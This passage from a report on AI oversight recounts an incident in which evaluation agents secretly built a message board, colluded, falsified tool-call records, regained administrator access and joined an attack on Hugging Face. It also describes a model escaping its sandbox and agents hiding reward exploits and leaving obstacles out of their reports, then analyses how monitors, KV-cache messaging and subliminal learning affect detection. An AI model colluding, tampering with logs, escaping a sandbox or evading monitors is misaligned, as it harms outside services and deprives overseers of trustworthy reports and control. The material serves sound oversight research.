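Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. METR found that these agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Training may have contributed to this inclination. OpenAI thinks agents began using improvised channels because they had generalised from training with the official collaboration tool. In one training run behind the main model in the attack, more serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply, but a developer who tracked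 only the overall rate would have missed this because that rate stayed roughly level.

### What overseers saw at the time

The messages were text, and people at OpenAI knew about the improvised board before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI's own timeline contains earlier and later signs too:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
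|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
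| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same service | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board in early July, or did not understand what the communication meant. Responders treated the June alert as a security matter within one evaluation. They had found a channel between agents, but the company had no rule requiring it to stop the test after such a discovery. Agents set up a new board one day after testing resumed.

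Better monitoring would probably have helped. The agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about the board and their plans to cheat, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding work, not research tests like this one. The company's later replay suggests that its expanded system would have raised the alarm in time. Such monitoring helps only if agents keep writing their plans down and somebody acts on the alerts.

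### What investigators could reconstruct

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The team matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so it could follow an idea from one agent to another. For example, it could see that two agents had separately invented personal mailboxes and that a third had copied the idea after looking inside another agent's mailbox.

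Investigators often needed a lot of surrounding material to understand even readable messages. One early post consisted of the word "help", a task name, a bug number and the words "no consumer seek idea". Other agents, many of them copies of the same model working on similar tasks, seemed to understand such messages immediately.

To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication through the package service. Agents had also exchanged files through outside services, which the board's records did not cover. Most transcripts lacked some activity, and none had a timestamp for each action, so the team had to reconstruct the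 order of events.

Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. METR found altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set. The ones it found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. This matters to investigators because they could check the other records against a log that agents cannot alter.

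The team had to rely on AI analysts because there was so much text, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had disguised it as harmless. METR found no specific case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR's broad account of the incident seems reliable because several kinds of record support it, but its descriptions of individual agents' motives are less certain.

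### Would different systems collude?

The agents on the board cooperated readily, which is relevant to an older dispute about using AI systems to check each other. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, rejects some researchers' assumption that several highly capable systems would inevitably collude against the people overseeing them. He argues that this assumption has drawn attention away from a promising way to make AI safer.

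Drexler argues that AI systems can collude more easily when few of them have to take part, when the plan still works if some refuse, when the systems are similar and can communicate freely, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. A designer can change these conditions. For example, one system could propose a plan and another, with different training and information, could look for faults in it, with no way for the two to contact each other. Neither system would have to be fully trustworthy, so long as they could not coordinate their deceptions.

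Critics reply that if 20 systems far more intelligent than people could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way that their designers had not thought of. Drexler regards this argument as too general to rule out an entire class of designs. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. But an overseer has to choose a particular arrangement, so it isn't enough to know that some resist collusion.

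Two copies of a model may have no reason to betray each other, and nobody knows how to make a model reliably treat its copy as a stranger. Drexler accepts that overseers may have to count several copies as one source of information, in which case approval from five copies is closer to one approval than to five. He adds that restrictions can work even on copies. Without a way to communicate, copies can't coordinate around something that only one of them has learned, and without a shared clock they would find it hard to time their actions.

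Critics also doubt that anyone can restrict communication between models that work on the open internet, where much of their economic value lies. Even without communicating, different models may share much of their knowledge because they have learned from much of the same text. Adding more systems might not help either. One critic points out that autocrats keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup.

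The July incident supports the critics' points about copies and communication. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one model, and they found a way to communicate even though their developer had meant to isolate them. Their large number did not prevent cooperation, since the plan could proceed without the few that stayed out. But OpenAI had not tried to create the conditions that Drexler recommends. The agents had similar tasks and shared an interest in fooling the scorer, and none had the job of reporting on the others. Two different models did cooperate, but both came from the same developer. The incident therefore shows how easily similar agents can work together when isolation fails, but it is much weaker evidence about a group designed to include rivals and auditors.

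### Messages made of activations

The investigators in July could at least read the board. Taylor lists a move away from text as a threat to oversight. Several research groups have already built systems in which models exchange activations, usually by sharing a KV cache.

When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two vectors from it, called a key and a value. The key helps later tokens determine how relevant the earlier one is, and the value is the information they take from it. The software stores both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. Normally, when one agent sends another a message, the recipient reads the text and builds its own cache. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a method that transforms the first model's cache and fuses it with the second's, so the second model can use the first one's processing of a document without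 receiving a written summary. The paper reports better performance and efficiency than text communication across a range of tasks and models.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends the idea to a team of agents. The agents do their intermediate reasoning in activations and pass it on through a shared working memory, and only the last agent writes out an answer. The method cut the text the agents produced by about 70 to 84 percent, which saves money on computation but leaves a monitor with less to read.

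These methods are becoming easier to use. *Cache-to-Cache* needs a trained component to translate between models, but *Think Before You Speak* (2026) does without one. It mixes the two caches number by number:

new value = (1 − α) × recipient's value + α × sender's value

Here α is a fraction that sets how much the sender contributes. If the recipient's number is 2.0, the sender's is 6.0 and α is 0.25, the result is 3.0. The method worked in both directions between larger and smaller models. The combination sometimes did better than either model alone, and the recipient began its answer much sooner than after an exchange in text. But the two caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only models from the Qwen3 family, which divide text into tokens in the same way, so the method would not yet work between arbitrary agents on the internet.

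A cache is also far larger than the text it replaces. In a model with 80 layers, where each key and value has 1,024 numbers, every token adds 163,840 numbers to the cache, so a message of 1,000 tokens would add about 164 million. A monitor could store all of these numbers but couldn't read them as text. The developer could require the sender to write a summary as well, but the recipient wouldn't depend on it, so the summary could be wrong or incomplete without affecting the work. Probes might help, although a probe trained on the recipient's usual activations could become less reliable when those activations are mixed with another model's numbers.

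Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in activations, store shared memories in them or receive parts of each other's KV caches. Redwood warns that opaque serial depth, which measures how far a model could reason without writing anything down, can miss communication between models, because two agents could exchange a lot of information while adding little to the depth.

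Redwood also wants companies to test whether their models can learn to communicate in ways that are hard to monitor, and to let outside experts review the results, perhaps every six months. The reviews would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, because a company can abandon an opaque design more easily early on. The tests Redwood sketches cover reasoning and actions but not communication between agents, so researchers would still have to design tests for that.

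Models may be able to hide messages in writing that looks ordinary, so text is not a complete safeguard either. But an overseer can at least see that a text exchange took place and read its apparent content.

### Memory and learning between sessions

A saved memory is a message to a later session, and the same change of format could affect it. Most agents now keep memories as written notes. If a customer-service agent records that a client prefers refunds by bank transfer, an overseer can read the note, correct it or delete it. Many systems also use vectors to search their notes, but the search still returns text. The vector memories that concern Taylor consist of the saved activations themselves. A later session could load them and act differently for a reason that no person can read.

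Memories can cause trouble even when they are written down. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. The investigators could work out what had happened because the material was still there. If it had been a set of vectors, they would have had to find out what the vectors represented in the model that loaded them.

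Continual learning goes further, because it changes the model's weights between sessions. What the model learns is spread across many of the same weights as everything else it knows, so there is no separate memory to inspect or delete. An audit describes only the version of the model that was audited, which later updates replace. If a company updates its model every night, an investigator looking into a month of activity needs about 30 saved versions to reproduce what happened. When many agents run on the same weights, something that one of them learned can reach all the others without any message passing between them.

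Ordinary training has already produced a mild case of this. OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt the package service on 6 July. But according to OpenAI, the agents that created the new board had been trained while agents could use the old one. Training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of creating another, and deleting the messages did not remove that habit.

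### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and this can pass on traits that the text does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent of the time afterwards. They found a similar effect when the model writing the numbers had been trained to behave badly, even after they removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

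The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, and a simplified calculation shows why. Call the change that gave the teacher its preference Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's output on the lists. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes its weights by

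η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ. The result is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the lists are about. This holds only for small changes, and a student that starts from different weights has no reason to move in the same direction.

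Later tests suggest that subliminal learning is real but fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Developers probably don't need to fear every model-written dataset, but they can't tell whether one is safe just by reading it. They also need to know which model wrote the data and whether that model is closely related to the one they are training.

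Subliminal learning doesn't require intent in the teacher model or awareness in the student model, so a monitor that looks for signs of a plan would find none. An overseer would have to test the student's behaviour before and after training, and could easily miss a trait that nobody thought to test for.

### Monitoring the group

Some group-level checks are simple. Agents that should be isolated have no reason to exchange messages, so a monitor could raise an alarm at the first few messages without judging what each one means. In the July incident, 76 agents posted 1,953 messages in the first six hours. Investigators later looked through the other records in the same part of the package service, and their initial impression was that fewer than 5 percent came from ordinary use. Anyone who opened ten of those records at random that week would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong.

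Agents that have permission to talk to each other are harder to monitor. An overseer can record who wrote and who read each item, then trace a suspicious action back to its source. METR did this after the event. A monitor working live would also need to know each agent's job, because the same message might be helpful from one agent and improper from another.

Activations might reveal a pattern too weak to notice in any one agent. Gao mentions AcMAS, which uses activations to detect attacks on multi-agent systems. Suppose a probe's scores for honest agents follow a bell curve, and collusion raises each agent's average score by half a standard deviation. If the overseer accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate, the probe will catch a single colluding agent only about 13 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of 25 such agents would, in principle, raise the detection rate to about 80 percent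 if their errors are independent.

The errors of 25 copies of one model probably aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' scores, the variance of the average is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

times the variance of a single score, where n is the number of agents. With a correlation of only 0.2, the detection rate for 25 agents falls from 80 to about 27 percent. Adding more copies would help little, because the variance can never fall below 0.2 of its original value. Here too, several copies may be worth not much more than one.

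If the overseer raises an alarm whenever any one agent scores high, false alarms become the main problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per agent and independent errors, a group of 1,200 honest agents would set off at least one alarm about 70 percent of the time. The overseer therefore has to set the threshold for the group as a whole. Gao's formula requires 59 harmless cases for a 5 percent limit, and these would have to be 59 separate groups, because all the agents in one group would count as a single case. Few developers are likely to have that many realistic examples of large groups.

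A group monitor also needs access to every agent in the group. A company that combines agents from three developers may hold all their messages but none of their activations, and each developer can see only its own model. The participants would have to agree in advance on who combines the evidence and who may stop the work. OpenAI plans to require escalation when agents or separate runs coordinate without authorisation, and to specify who can pause the activity. Under such a rule, the responders who found the message board on 27 June would have had to escalate it.

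## When does adding another channel improve detection?

Monitoring any one of the four channels misses some misbehaviour, so an overseer may want a second monitor that uses different evidence. How much it helps depends largely on whether it catches the cases the first one misses. Two fairly good monitors can be barely better than one if they tend to fail on the same cases or for the same reason, which researchers call correlated failure.

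### How often two monitors miss the same case

Suppose two monitors examine every case and either can raise an alarm. Misbehaviour then goes unnoticed only when both miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is r, the chance of this is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the share of misbehaviour that both monitors would miss if their errors were independent, where r is zero. The second term adjusts that share for correlated errors. With miss rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the square root is about 0.183. Both monitors would miss 6 percent of misbehaviour if their errors were independent, but about 15 percent if the correlation were 0.5. The better monitor alone misses only 20 percent, so the correlation removes most of the benefit of adding the other.

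With these rates, the correlation r can't exceed about 0.76. At that point the weaker monitor misses everything the better one misses, so adding it catches no more cases. r can also be negative if one monitor is strong where the other is weak. At about −0.33, the two together would catch every case.

An overseer can estimate r by staging misbehaviour and recording which monitors flag each case. Suppose that in 100 staged cases the better monitor misses 20, the weaker one misses 30, and both miss 15. The correlation is then (0.15 − 0.06) / 0.183, or about 0.49. The weaker monitor misses 75 percent of the cases that the better one misses, compared with 30 percent of all cases. The 75 percent figure is based on only 20 cases and could easily be wrong by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

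Each monitor's miss rate doesn't reveal this overlap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, compares monitors that see different parts of the model's work, including one that sees only the inputs and the chain of thought. Such comparisons show which evidence is most informative. To combine two monitors, an overseer also needs to know how many cases both missed.

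Monitors' errors are often correlated simply because the monitors read the same channel. Suppose that one in ten cases of misbehaviour leaves no trace in an agent's transcript, and that every monitor reads only transcripts. If each monitor also misses one in nine of the remaining cases, independently of the others, its total miss rate is 20 percent. Two such monitors would together miss 11.1 percent and three would miss 10.1 percent, but adding more could never bring the rate below 10 percent. If the overseer instead made the third monitor one that reads network logs, the combined miss rate would fall to 5.6 percent, even if that monitor missed half of all misbehaviour, provided that its errors were independent of the others'.

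### What the extra alarms cost

A second monitor also adds false alarms. The monitor in the earlier example of 1,000 coding sessions missed 25 percent of the improper edits and flagged 5 percent of the acceptable sessions. If the company adds another with the same rates and reviews every session that either one flags, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, as long as the false alarms are independent. Reviewers would then clear about 96 acceptable sessions instead of 49.

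The company could instead have spent that extra reviewing time by keeping one monitor and lowering its threshold. The table compares the options, assuming that the monitor's scores for improper and acceptable sessions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Arrangement | Improper edits missed | Acceptable sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 25% | 5% |
| One monitor with a lower threshold | 15.3% | 9.75% |
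| Two monitors with independent misses | 6.25% | 9.75% |
| Two monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 | 15.6% | 9.75% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second monitor does no better than lowering the first monitor's threshold, which takes no extra compute. If the false alarms overlapped to the same degree, the pair would flag only about 7.4 percent of acceptable sessions and keep a modest advantage over the lower threshold.

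This comparison matters most for channels that take a lot of money or reviewing time. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* argues that interpreting a model's internals does not by itself show a safety benefit over simpler behavioural methods. A probe or feature dictionary should therefore have to improve detection more than the best use of the same money and reviewing time on monitors that read text and actions. Even one that misses many cases on its own may meet this standard, because activations can contain evidence that the transcript lacks.

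### Parallel checks and sequences

Monitors work in parallel when each one examines every case. In a sequence, each later monitor examines only the cases that the previous one flagged, so the system catches misbehaviour only when every stage does. If one stage catches 95 percent of misbehaviour, the next catches 90 percent, and their errors are independent, together they catch 85.5 percent (0.95 × 0.90), which is less than either would catch alone.

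Developers accept this loss because a sequence saves computation and removes most false alarms. In the table, the stage that catches 95 percent of misbehaviour flags 10 percent of honest sessions, and the one that catches 90 percent flags 1 percent. The two stages' false alarms are independent of each other.

| Design | Caught, independent errors | Caught, correlation of 0.5 | Honest sessions flagged | Sessions the second monitor reads |
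|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, either can raise an alarm | 99.5% | 96.2% | 10.9% | All |
| Sequence | 85.5% | 88.8% | 0.1% | About 10% |
| Sequence with a 5% random sample of unflagged cases | 85.7% | 88.8% | About 0.15% | About 14.5% |

Correlation between monitors makes them less useful in parallel but slightly improves a sequence, because more of the cases that the first stage drops are ones the second would have missed anyway. This benefit is limited, since a sequence can never catch more than its weakest stage would alone.

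The random sample hardly improves detection. The first stage misses 5 percent of misbehaviour, the sample includes a twentieth of that, and the second stage catches 90 percent of what it receives, so the sample adds only about 0.2 percentage points. In this example, it also increases the number of sessions the second monitor reads by almost half. The sample is worth including because it lets the developer estimate how much misbehaviour the first stage misses.

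When misbehaviour is rare, adding a stage to the sequence can reduce false alarms to a number people can review. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions involve misbehaviour. The two stages in the table would pass on about 85 of these and 1,000 honest sessions. If a third stage caught 90 percent of the real cases it received and cleared 95 percent of the honest ones, people would receive about 77 real cases and 50 false alarms. The parallel design would give them around 109,000 false alarms. But the three-stage sequence would miss about 23 real cases, and people reviewing its output would not see them.

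Google DeepMind combines probes and a language model in a simple sequence, and Anthropic has built a similar system. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Anthropic's probes use all of a model's layers and examine both the user's request and the response, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and examine only the request. Anthropic's system targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google DeepMind's targets help with cyberattacks. Both detect misuse by people, so their results provide little evidence about how well a sequence would detect an agent that misbehaves of its own accord.

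### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses a sequence to look for that kind of misbehaviour in its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers. NDTV Profit describes what each one does:

| Layer | Evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flag as many possible risks as they can, even at the cost of false alarms |
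| 1. Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Look for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| 2. Investigating agent | Transcripts from across the agent's work, and the purpose of the task | Reconstruct what happened, if necessary by running code in isolation |
| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents | Compare the transcript with outside evidence and decide whether to alert a person |

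OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for frontier models skip the probes, which NDTV Profit attributes to the probes' sensitivity. In these workloads, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Skipping the probes removes one stage where a real case could be missed, but the reviewer then has to read far more.

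Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Layer 3 covers only sensitive workloads, including evaluations, training runs and internal Codex use. For other workloads, the security investigator can alert people directly.

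The evidence in layer 3 is probably the most independent, because network equipment records a connection regardless of what the agent wrote about it. But layer 3 works on cases the reviewer has already flagged, so it can correct a false alarm more easily than a miss. To catch what the reviewer overlooks, another monitor has to examine the same evidence in parallel. Conventional security tools can do this, as they did in AISI's test in July.

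People are the last stage of the sequence. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every workload. It does so only for frontier training, while paging for other traffic is limited to working hours and paging for internal Codex traffic is off. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

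A monitor also can't catch anything in traffic that never reaches it. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the version of the system in use until 21 July, but not the expanded version that followed. They found that about 10 percent of the internal Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, although the company has put its coverage at about 99.9 percent. A sequence that catches 85.5 percent of the misbehaviour in the traffic it receives would catch only 77 percent of the total if a tenth of the traffic bypassed it. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

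### The Hugging Face replay and the September incident

The main published evidence for the expanded system comes from two incidents. One is the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI replayed it through the system, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the breach occurred. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's view that such an alert would have let its staff stop the agents long before they reached any outside service.

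The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the company has published no independent validation of it. The outside investigation by METR (2026) did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. The replay also doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if they had known about the monitoring, and in July many of them worked hard to fool a check that didn't exist.

Whether an early alert would have helped also depends on the paging rules. The July incident began in an evaluation, and under the rules OpenAI described in October, an alert from an evaluation can page staff only during working hours. If an alert came at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would pass, more than twice the warning time in the replay. An automatic pause would avoid this delay.

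The replay provides little evidence for adding channels, because OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running during the July evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, safeguards it already used in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from applying existing monitors to more of the company's work.

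The September incident tested the monitoring system under real conditions. A model in training reached the internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of websites, and Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. The Tribune reports that training of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

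This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But OpenAI is the only source, and one detection can't establish a miss rate, since even a system that missed half of such escapes would have an even chance of catching any given one. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its October account included no detection rates. The probes aren't used in frontier training runs, so this success probably isn't evidence about activation monitoring either.

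In both incidents, the sandbox failed before any monitor could help. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, alignment training and safeguards that block actions alongside monitoring. A secure sandbox can prevent harm even when every monitor misses the attempt.

### When more evidence makes one monitor worse

The calculations so far assume each channel has its own monitor, but developers often give one monitor several kinds of evidence, as OpenAI does in its second layer. Real monitors can do worse with more evidence, whereas an ideal monitor never would, because it could ignore whatever didn't help.

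OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an example from AISI. In a security simulation that involved no real systems, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought.

OpenAI's card does not say how many records AISI compared or explain the increase. If the percentages are simple shares, the 51 percent figure requires at least 35 records, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 51. A gap of 32 points is then unlikely to be due to chance. But if most of the records came from a few scenarios, they would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent records, and the result might not hold in other settings.

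The monitor may have missed violations because the reasoning gave an acceptable purpose for an improper action and the monitor relied on it, much as human reviewers come to rely on an agent's explanation. The reasoning may also have been so long that the monitor gave less weight to the few commands that mattered. Or the monitor may have become less likely to flag actions in general, in which case it would also have raised fewer false alarms, and a lower threshold might recover some of the missed violations.

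Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If irrelevant text of the same length worsened the monitor's performance as much as the reasoning did, length would be the likely cause. If performance recovered when the monitor judged the actions before reading the reasoning, persuasion would be more likely. Testing a monitor from another developer would show whether the problem lay in the relationship between the two models, but AISI could not do this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models. AISI reported that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

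The result suggests that overseers should keep the action-only verdict, but not that they should discard the chain of thought. Exame also cites tests, published at the machine learning conference ICML, in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that an action-only monitor had missed. Overseers could run one copy of the monitor on the actions and another on both the actions and the reasoning, and let either raise an alarm. With the miss rates from AISI's test, the pair would miss at most 19 percent of violations, and 9.7 percent if their errors were independent. Adding the second copy could only increase detections, though it would also add false alarms.

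Two copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors, so the true figure would probably be closer to 19 percent. But even a poor second verdict can't cancel the first, whereas when one monitor reads everything and gives a single verdict, a persuasive explanation can outweigh the evidence from the action.

### Why related models share blind spots

The agent and the monitor in AISI's test came from the same model family, and AISI warns that such models may have similar blind spots. Related models usually learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. If neither has learned that a certain database command is destructive, the agent may use it and the monitor may fail to flag it. The monitor may also accept the agent's reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

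A monitor and the agent it checks could also share a standard of what is acceptable. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. A monitor built on one of these models might not flag another agent's incomplete report. Nobody has shown that this happens, but an overseer could easily test it by planting such omissions in reports and comparing how well monitors from different developers catch them.

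The best second monitor may therefore be a weaker model unrelated to the first. Suppose the first monitor misses 20 percent of misbehaviour. If the second is a related model that also misses 20 percent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, together they miss 13.6 percent. If the second is an unrelated model that misses 40 percent, but the correlation is only 0.1, together they miss about 10 percent. The comparison assumes equal false-alarm rates, which a weaker model may not achieve.

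Monitor quality still matters. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. A developer that keeps adjusting its instructions for one model will find it harder to judge how well another would perform.

Two monitors built on unrelated models can still fail for the same reason. If both rely on the same log and the log leaves out an action, both will miss it. If their designers tuned them on the same past incidents, both may be weak on new kinds of misbehaviour. Correct alarms from both can also go unanswered if they go to the same neglected queue.

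Methods of testing a model can also fail together. OpenAI evaluates alignment with fixed tests, records of real use, and simulations in which a model continues a real conversation using simulated tools. It argues that fixed tests, observations of real work and adversarial auditing together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. But a model may recognise both a fixed test and a simulated continuation as artificial, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems.

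It is hard to predict whether artificial tests will make models look safer or less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI expected models that often reason about how evaluators will judge them to respect warnings less often in real use than in comparable tests, but found that they did so more often. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial settings, but monitors can miss failures, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

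### Keeping a channel out of training

Training can create a new correlation. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its attempts at a task and a monitor catches 80 percent of the cheating, so it flags 8 percent of all attempts. The developer penalises every flagged attempt, and after more training the monitor flags only 1 percent. If it still catches 80 percent of cheating, the model now cheats in 1.25 percent of attempts. But the monitor would also flag 1 percent if the model still cheated in 10 percent of attempts and had learned to do it in ways that the monitor catches only a tenth of the time.

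A held-out channel, which the developer has kept out of training, can help tell these outcomes apart. Suppose a second monitor, on this channel, catches 60 percent of cheating and flagged 6 percent of attempts before the change. If the model has mostly stopped cheating, this monitor should now flag about 0.75 percent. If it still flags 6 percent, the model is probably hiding its cheating from the first monitor. Both figures leave out false alarms, which a developer would have to measure and subtract.

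The test works only if adapting to one monitor doesn't also let the model evade the other. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought would be a poor choice, because a model that stopped writing about its cheating would evade both. A log from a separate network device would be a better check, if the cheating left a trace there. Monitoring activations is somewhere in between, because training that changes what a model writes also changes what it computes.

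OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit a reward while hiding it in their reasoning, and has designed its monitoring to avoid encouraging them to hide it. NDTV Profit reports that when an attempt triggers a misalignment monitor during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. The monitors also run asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for an investigation. A developer who follows this rule has to accept that training may reinforce some misbehaviour its monitors have already detected.

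Under this rule, the monitor can still influence the model. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors raise flags during a training run and uses this when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause it. If a developer tried ten versions of a training method that produced equally dishonest models, and kept the model with the fewest flags, it would tend to keep the one whose dishonesty was hardest to detect. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a penalty on every attempt, but it accumulates as the developer makes more such choices.

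A held-out channel therefore loses some of its value each time developers change a model in response to what they find there. But they can hardly ignore a serious finding. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and evidence for such a case has to be able to change a decision. To limit this loss, a developer could keep some labelled examples and one kind of monitor away from the people who design the training, and use them only at a few fixed points, such as before a release. If the check found a problem and the developer retrained the model to fix it, the next release would need a check that hadn't guided the retraining.

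## Why do experts disagree about which channels will last?

Keeping a channel out of training is worthwhile only if the channel keeps working as models change, and experts disagree about which channels will. The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagree about, among other things, whether models will stop reasoning in text, whether watching actions can prevent enough harm, whether staged tests reveal how a model would behave outside them, and whether training a model to support oversight still works once the model is in use. Taylor lists another disagreement, about non-human concepts, which is part of a wider dispute over whether overseers can fall back on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent.

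Some of this disagreement arises only because experts have different time periods in mind. One researcher may say that action monitoring works, thinking of the coding agents of the next two years, while another says that it will fail, thinking of systems far more capable than any person. Both could be right. If they had the same system in mind and still disagreed, they would be disagreeing about how models work or what training does to them, which an experiment can sometimes settle. AISI's ratings stop at the full automation of AI research, so they don't cover the period after that.

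### Will latent reasoning replace written reasoning?

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, discussed several threats to written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. He said the most worrying was probably a move from transformers to designs that do more of their reasoning in latent space. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, which introduces a policy paper on the subject, also calls this the most concerning threat, because a model's internal vectors have so far been very hard to interpret.

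The reason to expect such a move is partly economic. In pretraining, a transformer can process every token of a text at once, because the text already exists. A recurrent network must finish each step before starting the next, so it is slower to train on huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own text one token at a time, so even a transformer must work in sequence and loses much of this advantage. As developers devote a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning, a design that passes a rich vector from step to step becomes more attractive. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, also points out that the field changes direction quickly, with reasoning models overtaking ordinary chatbots only about two years after the release of ChatGPT.

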